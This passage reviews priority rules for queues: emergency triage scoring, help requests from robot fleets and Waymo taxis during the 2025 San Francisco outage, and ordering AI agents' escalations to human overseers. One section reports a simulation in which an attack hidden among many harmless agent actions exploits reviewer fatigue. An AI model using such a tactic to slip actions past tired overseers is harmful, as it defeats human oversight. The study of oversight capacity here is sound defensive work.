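Hospitals rarely know their patients' cost of delay in such detail. In a simpler method, each patient earns points while waiting, at a rate that depends on the triage level, and a doctor who becomes free sees the patient with the most points. Kleinrock proposed this in 1964 for computer jobs. Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins applied it to triage in *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue* (2013).

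If level 4 patients gain one point a minute and level 5 patients gain half a point, a level 5 patient who has waited 50 minutes has 25 points and goes ahead of any level 4 patient who has waited less than 25 minutes. A less urgent patient therefore cannot be stuck forever behind new arrivals. Patients also move up gradually, whereas under the 1998 Canadian guidelines they jumped a whole level when their time ran out. If treatment times are equal and the harm from each extra minute of delay rises from zero in proportion to the wait, ranking patients by points is the same as the generalised cμ rule.

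Kleinrock had shown how to choose the rates to get a desired ratio of average waits, but triage needs more than averages because the Canadian targets concern the share of patients seen within a time limit. Stanford and colleagues worked out the full distribution of waiting times for a single server and illustrated it with a small treatment area for levels 4 and 5. On average, one patient from each level arrives every 25 minutes and treatment takes 10 minutes, so the doctor is busy 80 per cent of the time. The targets are to see 85 per cent of level 4 patients within an hour and 80 per cent of level 5 patients within two hours.

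If level 4 patients earn one point a minute, the department meets its level 4 target as long as level 5 patients earn no more than slightly under half a point a minute. It meets the level 5 target at practically any rate. The manager can therefore choose among the rates that meet both targets on other grounds. But if arrivals rise by 12.5 per cent, no rate meets both targets, because a priority rule can improve the use of spare capacity but can't add any.

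Bilodeau and Stanford (2020), in *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue*, study a variant in which less urgent patients start to earn points only after a set delay. A less urgent patient who has waited only briefly therefore cannot overtake an urgent patient who has just arrived. Managers can adjust the delay as well as the rates at which patients earn points. In both versions those rates come from the targets, so the resulting order is only as justified as the targets.

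### Adding complexity to urgency

Saghafian and colleagues tested the cμ rule on a model of an emergency department. *A New Triage System for Emergency Departments* appears to be an earlier account of the same work, so the two are not independent evidence.

The researchers focused on patients at levels 2 and 3 of a typical American five-level system. These levels made up about 80 per cent of patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, where staff treated both in the main area, with level 2 first. The researchers proposed taking a few more seconds at triage to ask whether the patient will need two or more rounds with a doctor. They called patients who will "complex" and the others "simple".

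In the model, the harm from delay is the rate at which waiting patients suffer adverse events, such as a dangerous heart rhythm. Saghafian and colleagues used this rate in a swapping argument like the one above to find the best order. For most hospitals, they expect that order to be urgent and simple, urgent and complex, non-urgent and simple, then non-urgent and complex. Urgency comes first, and complexity only settles the order among patients of similar urgency, because they expect risk to differ far more between urgent and non-urgent patients than treatment time differs between simple and complex ones.

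A more realistic simulation then used a year of arrival data from the hospital, with 22 beds and four doctors, each handling up to seven patients at once. Nurses in the simulation misjudged urgency for 10 per cent of patients and complexity for 17 per cent, in line with earlier studies. Ranking by both urgency and complexity reduced adverse events by 9.4 per cent and the average stay by 7.6 per cent, or 36 minutes, compared with ranking by urgency alone. The gain was larger when beds or doctors were scarcer, and most of it remained at error rates of up to 25 per cent.

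These are respectable gains for one extra question, but they depend on the model. It treats every adverse event equally, so a spell of high blood pressure counts as much as a heart attack, and it leaves out deaths because they are rare. It also assumes that each type of patient faces a constant risk while waiting, which does not fit a condition like testicular torsion.

Saghafian and colleagues also found that it was better to divide patients into streams by complexity and rank them by urgency within each stream than to do the reverse. Once each stream has enough staff for its workload, differences in treatment time matter less, and urgency becomes the main reason to see one patient before another. This finding supports the way large hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index to fill a fast track. It does not support moving a stable patient ahead of others in the same queue merely because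 the stable patient will take longer to treat.

Researchers from Harvard, Oxford and the Mayo Clinic, including Saghafian, designed a protocol to identify patients who can safely receive care without occupying a bed. They recently tested it for 13 weeks at Mayo Clinic Arizona, as Shryock (2026) reports. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Study*, the trial covered 11,015 patients, and the average stay fell by 11 minutes, or 4.2 per cent, with no increase in return visits within 72 hours. This gain is smaller than the simulated one, as one might expect in a working hospital. The trial supports using resource need to decide where patients go, but it did not test whether resource need should also decide who goes first.

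### How Vancouver hospitals chose the next patient

Staff already make trade-offs of this kind by judgement, and their choices are recorded. In *Patient Prioritization in Emergency Department Triage Systems*, Ding, Park and colleagues analysed more than 186,000 admissions to the four largest emergency departments in the Vancouver area between April 2013 and November 2014. All four used the Canadian scale. The chief nurse or an administrator usually chose the next patient, occasionally with advice from a doctor.

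Staff often did not follow a strict ranking by level. When patients from both level 2 and level 3 were waiting, they picked a level 3 patient 57 per cent of the time, partly because there were usually more of them. Within a level, staff departed from the order of arrival in 40 per cent of choices at level 2 and 53 per cent at level 3.

Ding and colleagues assumed that staff made these choices using the generalised cμ rule, with some randomness, and estimated the cost of delay that best explained which patients staff picked. The estimate accounts for age, sex, arrival by ambulance and 113 detailed complaints. It reflects how staff acted and may differ from the harm patients actually suffered.

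In all four departments, a patient's odds of being chosen next rose steeply with waiting time at first and then almost stopped rising. At one department, each extra minute raised a level 2 patient's odds by about 35 per cent during the first 13.6 minutes, and by only 0.1 per cent after that. The increase slowed after 8.5 to 18.4 minutes for level 2, where the Canadian target is 15 minutes, and after 18 to 20 minutes for level 3, where the target is 30 minutes.

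Ding and colleagues suspect that the targets caused the bend. As in Australia, a department's published figures do not improve when staff see a patient whose wait has already exceeded the target. However, none of the four departments had bonuses or penalties tied to the figures. Park told Medical Xpress (2019) that doctors might unconsciously prefer patients whose waits are still within the guidelines.

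The explanation is plausible but not proven. For level 3, the bend comes at least ten minutes before the target, and it may have another cause. If staff take the patients who look worst first, those still waiting after an hour are more likely to be patients staff have judged safe, so a longer wait would add little to their priority even if nobody cared about targets. Either way, waiting longer did little to raise a patient's priority past the bend, and more than three quarters of the waits in the data were past it.

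The researchers also checked whether staff favoured quicker cases, as the cμ rule recommends. A version of their model that ignored treatment time fitted the choices best in all four departments, though in one of them a version with average treatment times for each level fitted almost exactly as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that staff probably did not use treatment time, and that departments could improve by using it. The records may not be a fair test of this, because they measure treatment from when staff choose a patient until the patient leaves. That time averaged around seven hours at level 2, and a doctor is with the patient for only part of it. If staff favoured patients who needed little of a doctor's time, the data might not show it.

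The one exception came at the end of a doctor's shift, when staff were more likely to choose a last patient from a less urgent, less complicated level. The researchers left these choices out of the main analysis because staff may have been trying to let the doctor go home on time. Staff could evidently estimate which cases would be quick, and they sometimes used those estimates to choose patients.

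## Robots and driverless cars that ask people for help

Warehouse robots and driverless taxis call on remote staff when they get stuck. A few people usually cover many machines, so the fleet's operator needs a rule for which machine to help first. Researchers have compared several rules on simulated robots, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 strained one company's arrangements on real streets.

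### Fleet-DAgger's priority scores

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied fleets of robots that run the same control program and learn from the people who help them. At every time step, their method gives each robot a priority score. A supervisor who becomes free goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. Supervisors stay with a robot for a minimum time so that they don't switch too often.

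The researchers built scores from several signals. A constraint violation means that the robot is stuck, for example lying on the floor, and will stay idle until a person resets it. Uncertainty is how much several neural networks, trained on different parts of the same data, disagree about what the robot should do next. Risk is the estimated probability of a constraint violation. The researchers' own rule, C.U.R., puts stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk. During an initial period it ignores stuck robots, because resetting a robot, unlike steering one, produces no training data.

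A stuck robot loses about the same output for each minute it is idle. Risk is closer to a deadline at an unknown time, because steering the robot to safety only works before it falls. Uncertainty does not match any of the three triage criteria. It estimates how much the whole fleet would learn from the help, which is a reason to answer a robot that may be in no trouble. The scores leave out service time, but there were few quick cases to favour anyway, since a reset took five time steps and steering took at least five.

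The researchers judged the rules mainly by "return on human effort":

(supervisors ÷ robots) × completed tasks ÷ (1 + human time spent helping)

If 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 500 tasks using 49 units of human time, the return is 0.1 × 500 ÷ (49 + 1), or 1. If another rule completes only 400 tasks but uses 19 units, the return is 0.1 × 400 ÷ (19 + 1), or 2. The measure suits a warehouse, where output can be weighed against human time. It would suit a hospital or a busy road less well, because harm to other people affects the return only if it reduces the number of completed tasks.

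### What the experiments found

The simulations used 100 robots and 10 supervisors over 10,000 time steps, and each rule was run three times. The supervisors were fully trained control programs, not people. The robots had to walk on two legs, walk on four legs or manipulate a cube with a mechanical hand. C.U.R. completed the most tasks and had the highest return on human effort in all three settings, up to 8.8 times that of the other rules.

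Hoque and colleagues then ran each trained fleet for another 10,000 steps, during which supervisors only reset stuck robots. The number of completed tasks shows how much the robots had learned under each rule.

| Rule during training | Two-legged | Four-legged | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck robots only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertain, then stuck | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
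| Uncertain or likely to fail the task, then stuck | Not tested | Not tested | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. (stuck, uncertain, at risk) | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

In two settings, random assignment beat the rule that put uncertain robots first, and it beat C.U.R. in the setting with the hand. The researchers set the random rule to use about as much human time as C.U.R., so some of the differences in the table may come from how much help the robots received rather than which robots received it.

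Putting stuck robots first also had a drawback with the hand. The researchers suspect that the task was too hard for the robots at that stage, so resetting them promptly did little good because most would soon drop the cube again.

In the physical test, two people helped four robot arms push a small cube to a target. C.U.R. came first again, but only by a small margin. One reason was that a person could often choose between several equally good pushes. If the robot's networks had learned from such choices, they might predict different but equally good pushes, giving the robot a high score when it didn't need help.

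The number of supervisors mattered as well as the ranking. When one supervisor oversaw 100 simulated walking robots, the robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them. The fleet did about as well with 25 supervisors as with 50.

### Deadlines and help time in later work

Later researchers have not settled on the C.U.R. order. *IIFL* (2023), a follow-up on learning from supervisors who behave differently from one another, ranked uncertain robots above stuck ones. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), programs that predict anomalies alert a person, who decides whether to take over. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses short status messages to identify which vehicles are likely to need an operator.

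Other work uses deadlines or expected help time directly. Hoque and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Zheng and colleagues, who estimated how long each mobile robot had before it would stop and ranked the robots by that time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a 2022 method by Cai and colleagues for scheduling robots that can finish a task alone, or faster with help. That method assumes that every processing time is known in advance, but these times are hard to predict when a robot is stuck for an unknown reason.

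Wang and colleagues study software agents that share one person to answer their questions. They prove that no rule based only on each task's own state is optimal in general, because the best question to answer first can depend on all the others waiting. Fleet-DAgger scores each robot separately, as most triage scales do with patients.

Two recent papers on hospital delivery robots also consider the staff. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) treats each loading or handover as a task that takes time and needs a worker in the right place, and uses forecasts of staff support when dispatching robots. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) tests different deadlines for delivering specimens. In one scenario without robots, 55 per cent of all requests were late or incomplete with a 25-minute deadline, and 38 per cent with a 60-minute deadline. Adding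 robots changed these figures by less than a third of a percentage point under either of two dispatch rules. With four lifts instead of two, the figure for the 25-minute deadline fell from 55 to about 3 per cent.

The researchers had no data on how urgent the specimens were, so they assumed the deadlines, which were based on even less evidence than the Australian time limits.

Human supervisors also handle simultaneous requests less well than the simulated supervisors, who switched between robots without losing time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) gave remote operators of automated vehicles one to four simultaneous requests at road works. With four requests, vehicles waited longest for attention, and operators differed most from one another. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a city whose vehicles all suddenly need remote drivers. It compares 147,000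 requests for assistance with 19,072 remote drivers in the entire United States.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote assistant, a person in an operations centre, to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo adopted these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they produced a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation.

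In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that its cars wait until an assistant has dealt with the request. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks would instead carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a request went unanswered. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection, but that evidently did not help cars that were connected and waiting for a person.

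Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", and that the car resolves most requests before anyone answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

According to Waymo's filing, the cars had no notable trouble during the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5.55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so some reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds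 that not all the stops happened at dark signals, and that some were due to congestion or other drivers.

Waymo has not said how long its cars waited for answers, only that response times were longer than typical. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation agency. The 53-minute wait reported in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) was the time an emergency dispatcher spent on hold with Waymo's hotline, not a car's wait for an answer.

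The consequences are better documented. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. SFCTA reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the road. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco and others at the hearing that it had not paused immediately because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations.

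Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there have more context and send fewer requests. KQED reports that Waymo improved its staffing for major incidents but would not say by how much. According to SFCTA, the company is also creating a "triage-type" system for prioritising operational issues, though no account gives its ranking criteria. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

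### What each criterion would have recommended

Waymo has described how it matches requests to trained assistants, but not the order in which the assistants answer them. The following is therefore inferred from the reported events. The general range of tasks in the table comes from Waymo's letter, but the figures are invented.

| Request | Possible severity | Harm added per minute | Time to answer | Harm per minute ÷ minutes to answer |
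|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car blocking an ambulance needs a way round | Very high | 30 | 1 minute | 30 |
| Car in a traffic lane asks whether to cross a dark junction | Moderate | 2 | 10 seconds | 12 |
| Parked car may need cleaning | Trivial | 0.1 | 10 seconds | 0.6 |
| Collision, with the car pulled over and help on its way | Very high | 1 | 10 minutes | 0.1 |

Ranking by severity would put the blocked ambulance and the collision first. Most questions about dark junctions would wait, because each looks minor on its own. The collision would occupy an assistant for ten minutes, long enough to answer 60 of those questions. Waymo avoids much of this conflict by sending collisions to a separate specialist team, much as hospitals use a fast track.

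If every request had the same maximum waiting time, requests would in effect be answered in order of arrival, and the car blocking the ambulance would have to wait behind earlier ones. A shorter limit for cars in traffic lanes than for parked cars would work better. If the regulator's two-minute threshold became a target, it could distort the order in which requests are answered, as targets can in triage.

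Taking the quickest requests first would have helped most cars at dark junctions, but it would also have put the cleaning check ahead of the ambulance. The cμ rule gives the order in the table. It ranks the junction questions fairly high, even though each is small, because a car waiting in a traffic lane holds up other people every minute and one short answer may end the delay.

However, no order would have made much difference among similar cars. If 200 cars ask the same question, block similar streets and need equally long answers, their order in the queue only affects which street clears first. Ranking matters for exceptions, such as a car in front of a fire engine, and only if the company knows the fire engine is there. With emergency dispatchers waiting on hold, that information could easily arrive late. A California law now requires companies to let first responders reach a person by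 phone within 30 seconds.

It is also doubtful that assistants answered every request quickly. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once and each answer had taken 10 seconds, 70 assistants could have cleared the queue in about two minutes. The backlog suggests that answers took longer than usual, cars kept asking at one junction after another, or many assistants were busy with other requests. Gridlocked junctions with police directing traffic were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

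According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the gridlock could require freeing particular cars first. Answering the second car in a line does not get it moving while the first is still waiting. Hoque and colleagues' assumption that their robots were independent leaves out this blocking, as would a score calculated for each car separately. The congestion may also have produced more requests, in which case slow answers made the queue grow faster.

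Waymo's blackout marking probably helps more than any ranking could, because one decision by the staff replaces many separate answers. Aurora's default of parking the truck off the road lets it wait with little harm to anyone else. But a car at a crowded junction may have nowhere to pull over.

Faster answers can also do harm if they are wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The account does not show that the assistant was hurrying. But a request that takes seconds to answer can still have a severe outcome, so an overseer who clears a backlog by spending less time on each request may replace harm from waiting with harm from mistakes.

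## Ranking software agents' escalations by harm, deadline and overseer effort

People who supervise software agents face much the same problem as Waymo's remote assistants. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents. One is building a sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have stopped, and the same person has to answer both. Wang and colleagues also cite an internal study at Anthropic, where employees have begun to develop tools for triaging their agents' requests.

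### Harm from a wrong answer and harm from a late one

If an overseer answers requests in order of "potential harm", that can mean either the harm that follows if they approve something they should have refused, or the harm that builds up while the request goes unanswered.

Suppose one agent asks for approval to delete a production database, and another asks to shut down a web page that is leaking customer data. Approving the deletion by mistake could destroy years of records, but the records are safe while the agent waits, and the delay costs little more than storage fees. A mistaken shutdown would only take a working page offline for a while, but every minute without an answer exposes more customers. The leak is therefore more urgent, even though a mistaken approval of the deletion would do more harm.

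Emergency triage rarely needs to distinguish harm caused by waiting from harm caused by acting. Severity and urgency both describe what an illness will do to the patient, and a patient who needs a risky operation does not move up the queue because the operation is risky. With agents, the danger often lies in the action awaiting approval, so waiting prevents the harm.

Guidance on human oversight mostly concerns the harm from a wrong answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks an action, allows it or sends it to a person, depending on how reversible it is and how much damage it could do. These criteria help a designer decide when an agent should ask, but they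 are a poor guide to which waiting request to open first, because an irreversible action can often wait safely if the agent has not started it.

### What happens if nobody answers

Whether a request has a deadline depends partly on whether the system holds it, refuses it or goes ahead when time runs out.

| Default | Database deletion | Shutdown of the leaking page |
|---|---|---|
| Hold until someone answers | Records safe, storage fees continue | Leak continues |
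| Refuse after 10 minutes | Records safe, agent has to ask again or change its plan | Leak continues, and the request has left the queue |
| Go ahead after 10 minutes | Records lost if the request was a mistake | Leak stops, perhaps at the cost of a working page |

The "escalate" step in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suspends the agent until someone responds. Such a hold creates no deadline of its own, though events outside the system may, but a refusal does create one, and missing it means losing whatever the action was worth.

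If an agent goes ahead when its request times out, delay can cause the same harm as a wrong approval. Suppose a database deletion has a 4 per cent chance of being a mistake, and the mistake would cost 50,000 units. The request then carries an expected loss of 2,000 units when it times out. The overseer has to treat it as urgent, even though nothing about the database has changed.

Several designs refuse an action by default if nobody responds to the escalation in time. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that needs approval for any order of €50,000 or more, and the system denies the order if nobody answers within 600 seconds. Besanson argues that allowing the order would make escalation meaningless whenever overseers are overloaded. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a security specification, recommends denial when an approval request times out. For actions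 deferred until the system has more context, it makes denial the default and forbids letting them through on timeout. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose between ending a timed-out request and holding it.

Refusing by default is safe when the requested action is dangerous, but not when the action would prevent harm. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* lists permanently blocking a bank account among the actions that may need approval. If a thief is emptying the account, a refusal after ten minutes lets the theft continue. For protective actions like this, a better default might be a reversible substitute, such as a temporary freeze, while the original request stays open. Similarly, Aurora's trucks pull off the road when nobody has answered.

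The AARM specification also limits how many deferred actions can be pending in one session, and the system denies new ones past that limit. This keeps the backlog small, but it rejects requests because they arrive after the limit is reached, regardless of what is at stake. In Buttazzo and colleagues' simulations of computer tasks, the better version of the admission test rejected the least valuable task instead.

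How much a delay matters also depends on what the agent does in the meantime. Under *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), an agent that needs approval receives an estimated waiting time and can continue with other tasks. Wang and colleagues show that such an agent may do best to ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. In one of their examples, giving the agent one unit of other work changes its best first move from searching for the answer to asking at once. The chance that the person has to answer then rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Agents that can work while they wait may therefore send more requests, each less urgent.

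### Four escalations in one queue

Suppose four requests reach one overseer at the same time. The figures are invented. The third concerns a website's security certificate, and if that certificate expires, browsers will block visitors from the site.

| Request | Harm if wrongly approved | Harm per minute unanswered | Time until serious harm | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a database (agent has paused) | 50,000 | 1 | None in sight | 30 minutes |
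| Shut down a page that is leaking data | 600 | 100 | Already happening | 5 minutes |
| Replace a certificate that expires in 20 minutes | 400 | 0 now, 40 after expiry | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Choose between two naming styles in some code | 5 | 2 (agent idle) | None in sight | 1 minute |

Assume that unanswered requests stay on hold, that the overseer finishes one review before starting the next, and that the harm from delaying a request stops when the overseer answers it.

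| Ranking rule | Order | Total harm from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Largest harm if wrongly approved | Deletion, leak, certificate, style | 4,328 |
| Highest current harm per minute ÷ review time | Leak, style, deletion, certificate | 1,308 |
| Shortest review | Style, certificate, leak, deletion | 941 |
| Shortest time until serious harm, then shortest review | Leak, certificate, style, deletion | 557 |

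The first rule does worst because the leak runs for 35 minutes, most of which the overseer spends studying a deletion that could have waited. Dividing current harm by review time correctly puts the leak first. But under this rule the certificate has no priority next, because delaying it does no harm until it expires, so the overseer starts the 30-minute review instead. Li and colleagues' look-ahead rule addresses this weakness. Taking the shortest review first does fairly well here, but only because the leak happens to be quick to deal with.

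Ranking by time until serious harm comes close to the best possible result, 551, which the overseer would get by answering the style question before replacing the certificate. But someone has to decide how much harm counts as serious. The agent with the style question loses a little from the first minute, so a rule that counted any harm would rank its request level with the leak.

### The impact-and-urgency matrix in IT support

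IT support teams have ranked requests by impact and urgency for decades. Many follow ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. Impact is how much of the organisation an incident affects and how badly, and urgency is how soon the organisation needs it fixed. A grid combines the two ratings into a priority, commonly on a five-level scale, and each level usually has a target time for response or repair.

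| | High urgency | Medium urgency | Low urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium impact | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low impact | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Unlike a single rating of "acuity", the grid makes staff judge the two criteria separately before combining them. It also suits incidents well, because an incident is already under way and "impact" almost has to mean the harm of leaving it alone.

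Escalations are harder to fit into the grid because "impact" can mean two different harms. If it means the harm from a wrong approval, the paused deletion has high impact and low urgency, which puts it at level 3, the same level as a trivial request that expires in five minutes. If it means the harm from leaving the request unanswered, the deletion drops to level 5. An organisation using this grid for its agents would have to specify which harm it means, and the second gives the better order. The grid also leaves out how long each request takes to resolve.

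### How many requests an overseer can handle

Most of the 2026 papers on overseers' capacity are about how many requests should reach a person, and treat those that do as a single queue. Besanson uses a standard queueing formula to compare the average wait with an action's "reversibility window", the time within which someone can still undo the action without added cost. If the wait is longer than the window, the escalation comes too late to help.

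Suppose one overseer takes five minutes per request on average, and the window is ten minutes, as for the purchasing agent. By the formula, the average wait is 5 minutes with six requests an hour, 10 minutes with eight and 25 minutes with ten. Even with six an hour, about 18 per cent of requests would wait more than ten minutes. These figures assume that the overseer answers requests in order of arrival. If some requests could wait until tomorrow, answering the others first would get more of them answered in time without taking more of the overseer's time, but Besanson does not model this.

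*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that false alarms can fill the queue even when the system that flags actions is quite accurate. If agents take 10,000 actions a day and 10 are dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent sends the overseer about 200 harmless actions. Only about one in 21 flagged actions is dangerous.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. A language model helped score the risk of 125 actions proposed by coding agents, and the reviewer saw those that scored above a threshold. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never run. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. Each further review lowered the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 per cent.

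| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through with full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was never the safest policy. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, not from observing people. The labels are also open to dispute. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately on the 125 actions (kappa 0.52).

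Turan does not rank the escalated actions, but their order should matter a good deal if reviewers tire. By a rough calculation under Turan's assumptions, the reviewer who tires after 25 reviews would miss about 37 per cent of the 83 dangerous actions if they all came first. No real system could rank them that well, but that miss rate is lower than the 42 per cent Turan achieved by escalating less, so ranking may help as much as reducing the number of escalations.

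An attacker could also exploit the overseer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system escalated 88 per cent of routine actions, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40 per cent chance of success. When the system escalated 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) simulated content moderation in which ten items arrived every minute, more than the five reviewers could check. The system passed on only items above a risk threshold, which rose as the queue grew and fell when the automated classifier became less reliable. Compared with a fixed threshold, this reduced total cost by 55 per cent and severe errors from 41 to 2.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from responding to the queue, because a version that ignored changes in reliability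 still kept severe errors below 5 per cent. However, the fixed threshold was a weak comparison, because it left an average of only 0.22 items with the five reviewers, who must have been idle nearly all the time.

Raising the threshold also leaves the system to make more decisions alone when people are busy, which is close to the default that Besanson rejects. That may be acceptable for a borderline social media post, but hardly for deleting a database. Wang and Rachev do not rank items already in the queue.

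*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load per reviewer for each tier of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation should delay agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. Delaying or pausing agents slows the source of the requests, which hospitals cannot do. The organisation should also put known errors into the queue to test whether reviewers catch them. The tiers determine which requests need a person, but Reid and colleagues do not say in what order the person should take them.

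Two other papers treat requests as something to limit. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated software teams in 432 scenarios. The simulated developers wrote code only in the time left after supervising agents and resolving their escalations, so every escalation reduced the developers' own output. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested eight language models with a cap on how many questions they could ask per task. The cap made the two most efficient askers, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, significantly more efficient, but it did not determine which questions they asked.

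### Two papers that rank requests

Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, rank types of request. In their model, a chatbot tries each request first, and those it cannot resolve join a separate queue for each type. The person then works on the type with the highest value of

penalty per unanswered request × number waiting × service rate.

This resembles the cμ rule, with the number waiting as an extra factor. In simulations with five types of request, the method did better than rules that ignored the backlog.

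The extra factor stops any one queue from growing without limit, but it can delay the response to a rare emergency. Suppose one leak with a penalty of 100 is waiting with 60 style questions that have a penalty of 2 each, and all take equally long. The style questions score 120 (60 × 2) and the leak scores 100, so the person starts on the style questions. The method is better suited to a customer service centre, where most requests of a type matter about equally, than to overseeing agents that can do serious damage.

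Wang and colleagues rank individual questions. Their agents can look for an answer in existing records while they wait. In their example, the penalty for delay is 4 units per period for task A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The chance that the records contain the answer is 75 per cent for A, 10 per cent for B and zero for C.

| Questions waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
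|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

When only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, which is more urgent. Once C arrives, it is better to answer B and let A's agent search, because that agent will probably find the answer itself, leaving the person free for C. C's arrival changes which question the person should answer first, even though A and B are the same as before, so a score computed for each question separately cannot always be right.

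To deal with this, Wang and colleagues calculate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other and add up the results. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the expected cost of this method was on average 0.07 per cent above the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 per cent below that of three simple rules for when to ask. A version that ignored competition between tasks was 1.24 per cent above the lowest cost on average, but 21 per cent above it in the worst case. With 48 tasks, the pairwise method's cost was 12 per cent lower than that version's. Scoring each request separately is therefore probably good enough for someone overseeing four agents, but less so for someone overseeing fifty.

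The researchers also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, with a scripted program in place of the person. Their method had the lowest or joint-lowest average cost in all four settings. But every answer in the study's mathematical model takes one period, so the study cannot show how to weigh a one-minute question against a 30-minute review.

### A separate job for each criterion

Each of the three criteria could be used for a different decision. The harm from a wrong approval would determine how thoroughly the overseer reviews a request. The time until waiting does serious harm would determine the order of review. Effort would determine which overseer or queue receives the request, and would break ties. This is an inference from the triage and scheduling evidence, and none of the 2026 papers tests it. In the four-request example, it produces the order with a total harm of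 557, and the deletion still gets its full 30 minutes.

Like any ordering by deadline, the proposal can go wrong when the overseer cannot meet every deadline. An overseer following it could approve a newsletter on time and let a fraudulent payment go through. The choice of which requests to give up therefore has to depend on how much harm delay would cause.

Effort also matters when requests are not tied. Suppose one request needs a 30-minute review within the next hour, while twenty idle agents each have a one-minute question and lose 2 units for every minute they wait. If the overseer does the long review first, the agents lose 1,200 units during it. The overseer could instead answer all twenty questions first and still finish the review ten minutes before its deadline. Sending the quick questions to a second overseer would solve this, but a person working alone has to consider review time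 when choosing the order.

Letting harm alone set the depth of review also ignores how congested the queue is. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) analyse a single queue of AI-assisted work in which errors that escape review return later as extra work. They find that when the queue is congested, a rational reviewer checks fewer outputs and spends less time on each, because every minute of checking delays the rest of the queue.

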